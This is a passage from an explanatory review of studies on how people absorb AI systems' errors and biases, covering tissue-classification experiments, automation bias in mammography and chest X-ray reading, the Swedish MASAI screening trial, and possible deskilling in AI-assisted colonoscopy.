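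Samples that are exactly half dark partly separate the two explanations. The instructions give no answer for them, and the AI never labelled one, but a person who has moved her boundary to 35% will call them positive. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI put 58% of these samples in the category that its error favoured, compared with 43% for people who had not. In the third, the figures were 74% and 53%. If people were just slow to readjust, their errors on the 40%-dark samples should also have declined during the third experiment's unaided phase, but they did not decline significantly. Slow readjustment may still explain part of the result in the second experiment, which had a short unaided phase.

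Many participants knew that the AI made mistakes, but that is much less useful than knowing when it is wrong. When Vicente and Matute asked afterwards, 58% of those who had used the AI in the second experiment said they had noticed errors, as did 81% of participants in the third.

### Repeating the experiment

Researchers from the same group have repeated the experiment and found the same result. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) gave the task to 86 medical students, half of whom used the AI. Those students made more errors on the critical samples than the others, both while they could see the AI's labels and after the labels were removed. Nobody told the students whether their answers were right, so the AI's labels were the only indication they had of the correct answer.

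In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) moved the AI's fault to samples that were 60% dark, and people's errors moved to those samples too. Among people who had received no warning, the error rate fell from 35% with the AI to 24% once it was gone, compared with 6% among people who had never had its help. This is good evidence that the errors came from the AI and not from some difficulty in the pictures. However, all these experiments use nearly the same task, so they provide little evidence about how far the effect extends beyond it.

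### Biases that pass back and forth

Glickman and Sharot (2024) found something similar with faces in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the arrays were sadder, but people called 53% of all the arrays sad. They then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it called 65% of new arrays sad.

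The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. People were right only 63% of the time, and when the network can't easily predict someone's answer from the faces, it can match more answers by guessing the more common one. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", it classified every array as sad. When they trained it on correct answers with just enough switched to create the same 3-point bias, its bias stayed at 3 points.

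They then recruited 50 new people, who judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9% of them sad. Next, these participants judged 300 arrays with the network. For each array, they gave a first answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. Their first answers were "sad" for 56.3% of the arrays, rising from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last.

Participants gave their first answers before seeing the network's answer to the same array, so they could not have been copying it. They must have picked up the bias from earlier arrays. But this does not quite test whether the bias persists after the network is gone, because participants knew its answer would appear a moment later and may have been trying to guess it.

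A bias like this can change people's errors without making them less accurate. Suppose a person gets 63 of every 100 arrays right. If she calls half of the arrays sad, about half of her 37 errors are happy arrays she calls sad, and the rest are sad arrays she calls happy. If she calls 61 sad and still gets 63 right, the split is about 24 to 13, which is closer to the network's own split of roughly 25 to 9. These totals don't show whether she and the network are wrong about the same arrays, but the shift makes that more likely.

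### Is it the AI or the bias?

A comparison group of 50 people saw other people's answers instead of the network's, and they didn't become more biased in the same way. They called 51.5% of the arrays sad, compared with 50.6% beforehand, a difference that could be due to chance. They also changed their answer in only 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for people who saw the network's answers. But the people whose answers they saw had called just 55% of the arrays sad, so there was much less bias to learn.

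To separate the two influences, Glickman and Sharot lied to two more groups about where the answers came from:

| What people saw | What they were told | Called sad in the last block | Changed their answer when contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's answers | An AI | 61.4% | 33% |
| The network's answers | A person | 55.3% | 17% |
| People's answers | An AI | 54.6% | 32% |

Labelling the answers people saw as "AI" was enough to make them defer to those answers about twice as often. The label had less effect on people's own first answers, which shifted most when the answers they saw came from the network and they knew it. Glickman and Sharot recruited these groups separately, so small differences between them may not mean much.

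Another of their experiments did take the AI away before the final test. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. Participants saw six faces at a time, of men and women from three racial groups, and picked the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a group that saw abstract patterns instead of the pictures, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

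The pictures appeared for only a second and a half at a time, and nobody asked participants to learn anything from them. Glickman and Sharot interpret the demographic data as showing that favouring white men this heavily is a bias. But the question has no right answer for any particular set of faces, so the experiment measures a change in expectation rather than the number of errors.

### When the outcomes contradict the AI

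People in the tissue experiments had little chance to discover that the AI was misleading them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (July 2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested whether people would drop an AI's mistakes if they could see the results. Their two experiments involved 223 people who said they were practising doctors.

Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had classified 30 as having high sensitivity to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the classification did not predict how well the drug worked. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both, the difference between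 the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors' choices help explain the first result. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients got better. The recovery rates imply that about 65% of them recovered, compared with 48% of the others. The AI would therefore have seemed right to a doctor who only counted recoveries. To see that it was wrong, a doctor had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but the doctors left an average of only about three of their 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

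That can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Both groups therefore recovered at the same rate no matter whom the doctors treated, yet they still rated the drug about 20 points higher for the patients the AI had favoured. (They also thought that it worked reasonably well for everyone. The AI may not be to blame for that, since people often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, and no group of doctors worked without the classification.)

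The doctors may have been behaving partly sensibly, because they knew nothing else about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or well tested. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results can't fully separate bias from reasonable deference. In an earlier study, lay people made the same mistake with a classification that the researchers had not explicitly attributed to an AI, so the problem may be trust in labels generally.

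These experiments don't test carry-over in the strict sense either, because the AI's label stayed on the screen beside every patient. But they cast doubt on the idea that feedback will correct what people learn from a model. When people act on a model's advice, the advice affects which outcomes they see. For example, a clinician who accepts a negative prediction may never order the test that would have shown it was wrong.

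### Learning good habits from a better judge

People can learn good judgment from a machine in much the same way. Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate the percentage of dots in a cloud that were moving right. Participants made each estimate before seeing an algorithm's. When the algorithm was accurate, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. When it overestimated by an average of 25 points, their estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high, so they absorbed only a small part of its bias. The shift was larger, at 5.0 points, among 50 other people who worked only with the biased algorithm, and for longer.

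Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot measured equal influence from both. A reviewer may therefore believe that a biased model has not influenced her when it has.

The best evidence of lasting improvement comes from the board game Go. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and superhuman programs became available the following year. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move KataGo would have chosen. The quality of professional play barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply.

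Professionals don't have a program to consult during a match, so they must have been playing better on their own. They might simply have memorised the programs' favourite openings, but three findings count against this:

- About 60% of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved as well.
- By the 21st move, 99% of games had reached a sequence that appeared in no earlier game, yet play also improved between moves 21 and 50.
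- Players answered better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

Players also left familiar sequences earlier. Before the programs arrived, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on Shin and colleagues' index of quality. Afterwards it was 0.09 points worse. Working with stronger programs seems to have made these players more inventive as well as more likely to copy the programs' moves.

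The study has no comparison group, since nearly every professional could study with the same programs, but the improvement came so soon after the programs arrived that they are the most likely cause. A more serious weakness for this question is that the study uses a program to measure the quality of play. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of Go, goes further and measures learning as a shrinking gap between people's decisions and the AI's. If players had picked up a mistake that the programs share, both methods could count it as progress. That risk is reasonable in Go, because the programs play so much better than people. Either method would be a poor way to test whether doctors had learned a diagnostic model's errors.

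Similar learning may happen in clinics. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes a nurse practitioner at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto who oversaw a model that assessed kidney ultrasounds. The model was in a "silent" trial, in which researchers ran it on real patients without using its output to guide their care. She began to anticipate its assessments, and over three years the share of children with swollen kidneys whom she sent for an invasive scan fell from 80% to 58%.

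The hospital attributes the change to the model, but the change was in one clinician, who also gained three years of experience over that time. Fewer scans are an improvement only if the children who went without them did not need them. The case does show that a model's output may influence a clinician's judgment even when it is kept out of patients' care, if she sees it elsewhere. The researchers call this effect "induced belief revision" and warn that it could also make practice worse.

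### From minutes in an experiment to years at work

The tissue task took people about 13 minutes in the 2026 experiments. In one sitting, they learned a rule, encountered an AI that contradicted it, and then worked alone. An experienced pathologist has not just learned the skill and has thousands of earlier cases to compare with a faulty label, which should make her harder to mislead. The results from medical students and doctors don't settle whether experience protects people, because the researchers used invented diseases so that medical knowledge would not help. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute told Scientific American that the premise of the 2023 study "is not consistent with medical imaging".

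The AI's fault was also unusually easy to learn because it got one recognisable kind of sample wrong every time, in the same direction. A real model may fail on scans from one type of machine, or on a rare tumour that looks different in each patient, and its errors may seem to have no pattern. People can copy such errors one at a time while the model is running, but they have no simple rule to learn. They are therefore most likely to keep making a model's errors after it is gone when the model has a consistent bias, such as treating a certain kind of patient as low risk. Those errors would also do the most damage if a whole profession learned them.

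Longer use could make the effect stronger. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people's bias grew from block to block, and in the second and third tissue experiments, people made more of the AI's errors in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first. Trainees may be especially at risk because they have fewer habits of their own and may treat the model as a teacher. At work, however, people talk to colleagues and sometimes learn how a case turned out, which could weaken the effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

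Time away from the model could also weaken the effect. The fall from 35% to 18% in the second tissue experiment came within minutes of the AI's removal, and the remaining effect might have disappeared by the next morning. Or it might have become a habit, as the Go players' improvements seem to have done over several years of study. Glickman and Sharot say that how long the bias lasts is still unknown, and that it probably depends on how long people were exposed to the AI and how obvious its bias was.

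## Do radiologists miss what the model misses?

In one experiment with screening mammograms, radiologists found far fewer of the cancers an AI had missed when they read with the AI than when they read alone. This happened even though radiologists have years of practice and their software's errors are rarely as regular as the ones planted in the tissue experiments. In a large Swedish trial, AI helped radiologists find more cancers overall. Both findings can be true, because a rise in total detection doesn't show whether radiologists and software now miss the same cancers.

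### How AI enters image reading

In breast screening in Britain, Norway and Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). Screening programs can add AI at several points. It may mark or score suspicious regions while a radiologist reads. It may show its assessment only after the radiologist has recorded her own, which she can then revise. Or it may sort the mammograms beforehand, so that those it scores as high risk get two readers and the rest get one.

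AI can also work as a separate reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high enough AI score sent the case to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI therefore couldn't affect the radiologists' first opinions, but it could affect the discussion.

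When a radiologist does see the software's output, she can go wrong in two ways. She makes an error of commission if she accepts a false mark, and an error of omission if she misses a lesion because the software didn't mark it. Errors of omission are harder to catch because a false mark gives her something to examine, whereas a cancer the software missed is unmarked, like healthy tissue.

### A mammography experiment with planted errors

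*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists placed mammograms in the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram appeared beside a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

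| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, were over twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to choose the correct category. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error of commission. Experience hardly mattered when the suggestion was right.

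These gaps don't measure how many mistakes the suggestions caused, because Dratsch and colleagues compared readers' accuracy after right suggestions with their accuracy after wrong ones, not with their accuracy without suggestions. If the inexperienced readers would have got 60% of the mammograms right by themselves, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 points and right suggestions raised it by about 20. The drop would be smaller if the 12 mammograms happened to be difficult. Readers can also choose the wrong category without missing a cancer.

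Sánchez warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and was wrong so often. People tend to check reliable tools less, so each error by a more accurate system might be more likely to mislead a reader. But such a system would make far fewer errors, so the total harm could still be smaller.

### Cancers the software leaves unmarked

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested for errors of omission using real mistakes made by a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without the AI, then read them again with it six weeks later. The AI marked every region it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion.

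The AI missed 14 of the cancers. The median reader found 71% of these (ten cancers) when working alone and 39% (five or six) with the AI. This is much better evidence of convergence than the earlier experiment, because it compares the same readers on the same cases with and without the AI.

But the readers sometimes rejected the AI's false marks. On 14 cancer-free cases that it had marked falsely, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. Even without the AI, then, they misread most of these cases. They may have improved partly because the marks came with scores, and a low score can be reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI scored two regions at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman for more tests when they worked alone, but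 only two did with the AI.

Both results would appear if the readers had become less willing to recall anyone. They all worked alone first and with the AI second, so the order may explain part of the change. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, a far higher error rate than in ordinary screening. This was a pilot study.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 when they worked alone. That difference is small next to the fall in detection, so readers may have looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them.

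The same influence can appear to help radiologists on a more balanced set of cases. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists were more accurate with AI support and spent more time on regions that contained real lesions. But AI that directs their attention well in most cases may still direct it away from the few cancers it fails to mark.

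False marks seem to mislead mainly less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain scans with and without AI. Among scans with a false mark, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. The NHS readers were experienced too, yet they missed many more of the unmarked cancers. Perhaps experience helps specialists recognise that a marked vessel is harmless but doesn't protect them in the same way when the AI marks nothing, though both experiments are too small to settle this.

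AI can also influence a radiologist after she has made her own reading. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees gave their reasons for revising their first readings after seeing an AI's output. Sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust was the main reason. A trainee who missed a cancer could therefore become more confident in her reading because the AI missed it too.

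### Are colleagues' mistakes easier to catch?

Radiologists also influence one another, so a reader working with AI should not be compared only with an ideal, fully independent reader. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compared how radiologists check an AI with how they check a colleague. The mammograms came from 220 women and included 95 cancers. Either a commercial AI or one of five radiologists read each case first. Four other radiologists then saw the first reader's marks and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own.

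Second readers checked the AI more sceptically. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI. Second readers also corrected errors in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source of the first reading, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8%, compared with 85.0%), mostly because the AI raised more false alarms.

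The extra scepticism mainly removed false marks. First readers, human and AI combined, missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader also missed it in 32 of them. Second readers also dismissed 13 correct marks from the AI. A second reader who can see the first reader's marks is therefore a limited safeguard against omissions, even when both are human. Sossavi and colleagues let second readers see the marks to study how they would behave, whereas many screening programmes keep the two readings separate.

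### Too little weight, and still misled

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from Stanford's health system. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included laboratory results, vital signs and the treating doctor's notes. The AI, called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each abnormality, but it was not given the history.

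Chest X-rays often have no definitive test to check them against, so Agarwal and colleagues treated the average opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

Yet showing radiologists the model's predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Showing them the clinical history did, bringing their probabilities 4.0% closer to the specialists' verdicts. Offering some of the radiologists bonuses for accuracy did not significantly change the results.

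Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' assessments 18.3% closer to those predictions. Their accuracy did not improve over all cases, because they became more accurate when the AI predicted with confidence that an abnormality was absent but less accurate when its predictions were uncertain.

That combination suggests that their errors became more alike. Suppose h is a radiologist's probability, a is the AI's, and y is 1 if the abnormality is present and 0 if it is not. Their errors are h − y and a − y, and

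(h − a)² = (h − y)² + (a − y)² − 2(h − y)(a − y)

The AI's errors are the same whether or not anyone sees its predictions. If the radiologist moves closer to the AI while the average size of her own errors stays the same, the average product of their errors must grow, so the two make more of their large errors on the same cases. This reasoning applies to squared distances. Agarwal and colleagues report average distances instead, so their results strongly suggest this pattern but don't prove it.

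To find out why the AI's advice did so little good, they fitted a model of how radiologists combine it with their own opinion:

reported log-odds = b × (AI's evidence) + d × (own log-odds)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that an abnormality is present to the chance that it is absent. For a person who combined the evidence perfectly, b and d would both equal 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight and their own opinion nearly full weight.

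That mistake alone would have made the AI less helpful than it should have been, but not harmful. Their other mistake was a form of correlation neglect. In the model that best fitted their answers, they treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were reading.

Suppose an abnormality is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a cloudy patch on a lung and puts the chance at 50%. The AI puts it at 30%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate is a warning, because it is three times the usual rate. But the AI would have given a higher number if it had treated the same patch as strong evidence, so its answer should reassure her. If only 35% of patients who get this pair of opinions have the abnormality, she should lower her estimate from 50% to 35%. With the estimated weights, she would instead raise it slightly, to about 59%.

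Radiologists who neglect the overlap can therefore misread the direction of the evidence as well as exaggerate its strength. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this neglect would push radiologists the wrong way in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases, the AI made their probabilities less accurate by an average of 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, where the theory predicts that the AI should help, their accuracy improved by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, where the theory makes no firm prediction, it fell by 0.032, so the gains and losses almost cancel overall.

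Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that either the AI alone or a radiologist without AI should decide most cases. That division may not suit newer tools or longer use, because CheXpert is an older system that uses only images, and the radiologists got no feedback to help them learn when it was reliable.

In one part of the experiment, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' cases in four sessions at least two weeks apart. Their assessments moved towards an AI prediction that was on the screen, but not towards one they had seen for the same patient in an earlier session. They therefore showed no sign of remembering the AI's answers to particular cases. They could still have learned a general habit from the AI, which this comparison would not detect.

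### Which radiologists benefit

About 48% of the radiologists were more accurate with the AI than without it, which is roughly what one would expect when the average effect is close to zero. Some of the differences between individuals must be due to chance, but the radiologists also varied in how much weight they gave the AI's evidence and their own.

In 2024, Yu and colleagues used data from the same experiment to try to predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. According to Agarwal and colleagues' summary of the result, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted how much a radiologist gained. A 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin found that radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

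The mammography experiment, in which experience gave some protection, measured resistance to wrong suggestions. Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of right and wrong ones, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. An experienced reader who resists bad advice may also resist good advice, and so gain no more than a trusting beginner. A hospital that wants readers who catch an AI's errors would have to test for that directly.

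### What the Swedish trial found

The strongest evidence on actual patients comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with AI or to standard double reading. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the others.

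*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years if no further round is due.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
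|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, but the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and it did. The improvement in the share of cancers found is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, whose radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

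There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Those counts and the shares in the table imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later as interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers were probably growing too slowly to cause symptoms within two years. Finding them early may help some women, but it doesn't show that readers got better at catching what the AI misses.

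### Why better detection does not settle the question

The trial's published totals are consistent with different patterns of shared error. Suppose an AI alone would find 850 of 1,000 cancers and miss 150. The figures below are invented, but they give radiologists about the same detection rates as in the trial. In the second and third columns, radiologists work with the AI. They find the same number of cancers in both columns, but not the same ones.

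| | Without AI | With AI, as independent on its misses | With AI, less independent on its misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by readers, of the 850 the AI finds | 680 | 745 | 775 |
| Found by readers, of the 150 the AI misses | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Total found by readers | 740 | 805 | 805 |
| Missed by both | 90 | 90 | 120 |
| Error correlation | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

In the third column, readers catch only half as many of the AI's misses as they did alone, but researchers who counted only the total would report the same success as in the second column. To tell the two cases apart, they would need the AI's score for every cancer in both groups. They would have to run the software afterwards on the mammograms of women who had standard screening, then compare how many of its misses the readers caught in each group.

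MASAI's design could make radiologists miss the same cancers as the AI even if none of them deferred to its score. One radiologist, instead of two, read each mammogram that the AI scored below 10. If each radiologist independently missed 40% of the cancers in these mammograms, both would miss only 16%. Real readers' errors overlap, so a second reader helps less than this. But the time saved on low-risk mammograms may help radiologists read the others more carefully.

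### Cancers that AI and unaided readers both miss

Several programmes have run AI on old mammograms that radiologists read without it. These comparisons show how much the errors overlap when radiologists work without AI, though not whether AI influences them. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* used data from Norway's national programme. If the AI had flagged the tenth of examinations it scored highest, it would have missed 7% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening and 62% of the interval cancers, which they had not found.

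Some of that overlap probably reflects cancers that were invisible at screening or had not yet developed, rather than failures of judgment. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, had three Norwegian radiologists re-examine the screening images of 46 interval cancers, knowing where each cancer was. They saw nothing suspicious in 19 cases, and an AI located only one of those cancers. Eight of the 46 had been obvious enough to count as likely errors by the original readers, and the AI located five of these. The AI could therefore have helped with most of the clearest mistakes, though the numbers are tiny.

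The overlap also depends on the patients. Matias and Shetty (2026), in *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK*, report that Google's AI could detect 25% of the interval cancers that readers had missed in NHS data. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* found that the tool it studied located only 3 of 18 cancers among patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers. Scars and markers may make cancers harder for both people and software to detect.

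A newer model can get better at detecting the cancers radiologists find without getting better at detecting the ones they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the same software on Norwegian data. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one, the share hardly changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%.

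MASAI used the older version, so these figures give a rough idea of how much harm its results could hide. About 13% of the cancers that unaided Norwegian readers found had a score below 10. If Swedish readers working with the AI lost 45% of such cancers, as the NHS readers did with the cancers their software missed, they would miss about 6 of every 100 cancers that they would have found alone. The real loss may well be smaller, since the AI would still mark some low-scoring cancers. But a loss of 6 in 100 could easily go unnoticed in a trial where the total number of cancers found rose by 29%.

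## Does relying on AI weaken unaided skill?

Several experiments show that people do worse alone just after working with an AI, mainly when they have used it to get answers. It is much less certain that experienced professionals lose long-held skills. Three studies have tested this in colonoscopy. One found a fall in unaided detection and the other two did not, but their results conflict less than they seem to.

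### Three ways to do worse alone

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, which are polyps that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks anything in the live video that looks like a polyp. Suppose that after a year of using the software, a doctor finds fewer polyps without it than she should.

People who rely on AI may lose skills they once had. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a clear case from accounting, which the researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila published in 2018. A group of accountants had used an automated system, though not an AI, for more than a decade. When they had to work without it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

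A doctor who trained with the software from her first week may never have had the unaided skill. A before-and-after comparison would find no loss, so researchers would have to compare her with people who trained without the software. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* describes an editorial warning that detection software could cause gaps in trainees' skills and hide those gaps until someone takes the software away.

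Another possibility is that an endoscopist keeps her ability to search but pays less attention because she is used to having help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. It also cites one in which viewers' eyes moved less over colonoscopy video when detection software was running.

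A single test just after the software is turned off can't show whether someone who does poorly has stopped paying attention, lost a skill, or never learned it. Her attention could return within a day, once she knows that nothing else is checking the screen. She would need practice to recover a lost skill, or training to learn one she never had.

### A lost skill is not a shared error

Someone can get worse at a job without starting to make the same errors as the model. Suppose an endoscopist has come to rely on software to find small, flat polyps, which it does reliably. When the software is off, she misses them. The software gets those cases right, so her errors overlap with its errors less than they used to.

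Lost skill could still lead to shared errors once she has the model's advice again, because a person with a weak opinion of her own has good reason to defer. Suppose an assessor combines her own estimate of some storm damage with a model's, and gives each a weight in proportion to its precision. If her precision is h, the model's is a, and their errors are independent, then the correlation between her final errors and the model's is

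√( a / (a + h) )

Suppose a person combines her own estimate with a model's, giving each the best possible weight, and their errors are independent. If she is as precise as the model, the correlation between her final error and the model's is 0.71. If her skill fades until her precision (the inverse of her error variance) is a quarter of the model's, the correlation rises to 0.89. She weighs the advice perfectly in both cases, but in the second she has less evidence of her own to offset the model's mistakes.

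The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues fits this account, since the least experienced readers were the most likely to err when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But it compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that losing skill made anyone easier to mislead.

### A fall in detection in Poland

Budzyń and colleagues used a trial already under way at four Polish centres. Late in 2021, the centres installed detection software that came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the "off" days in the three months afterwards. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures with the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

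Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

A more serious possibility is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. That freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. But they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no record of how long the endoscopists spent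 looking, which could also affect how much they found.

On days when the software was on, the endoscopists found an adenoma or cancer in 25.3% of 734 patients, which is less than they had found with no software a few months earlier. If their skill had declined, the software was making up for only about half of the loss. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same software raised detection by about a fifth. If it did so here, the unaided rate among these patients would have been about 21%, close to the 22.4% that the endoscopists achieved without it, and the results would not point to a loss of skill.

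The fall was also very uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. These figures imply that the women account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. Rates also fell the most at the centres where they were initially highest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

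Even if the loss was real, it may have mattered less for patients than the headline figure suggests. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. But these are rare, so the study could easily have missed a moderate change.

### No clear fall in Norway

Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian study designed to look for lasting effects. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had detection software, while they used it, and after they stopped. Six were experienced, having already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

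| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided colonoscopies | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, judged by eye |
| When the later unaided work took place | Between days with AI | After AI use had ended |
| Experienced endoscopists' unaided detection | 28.4% → 22.4% | 28.3% → 27.2% |
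| Odds ratio for experienced endoscopists (95% interval) | 0.70 (0.55 to 0.90) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
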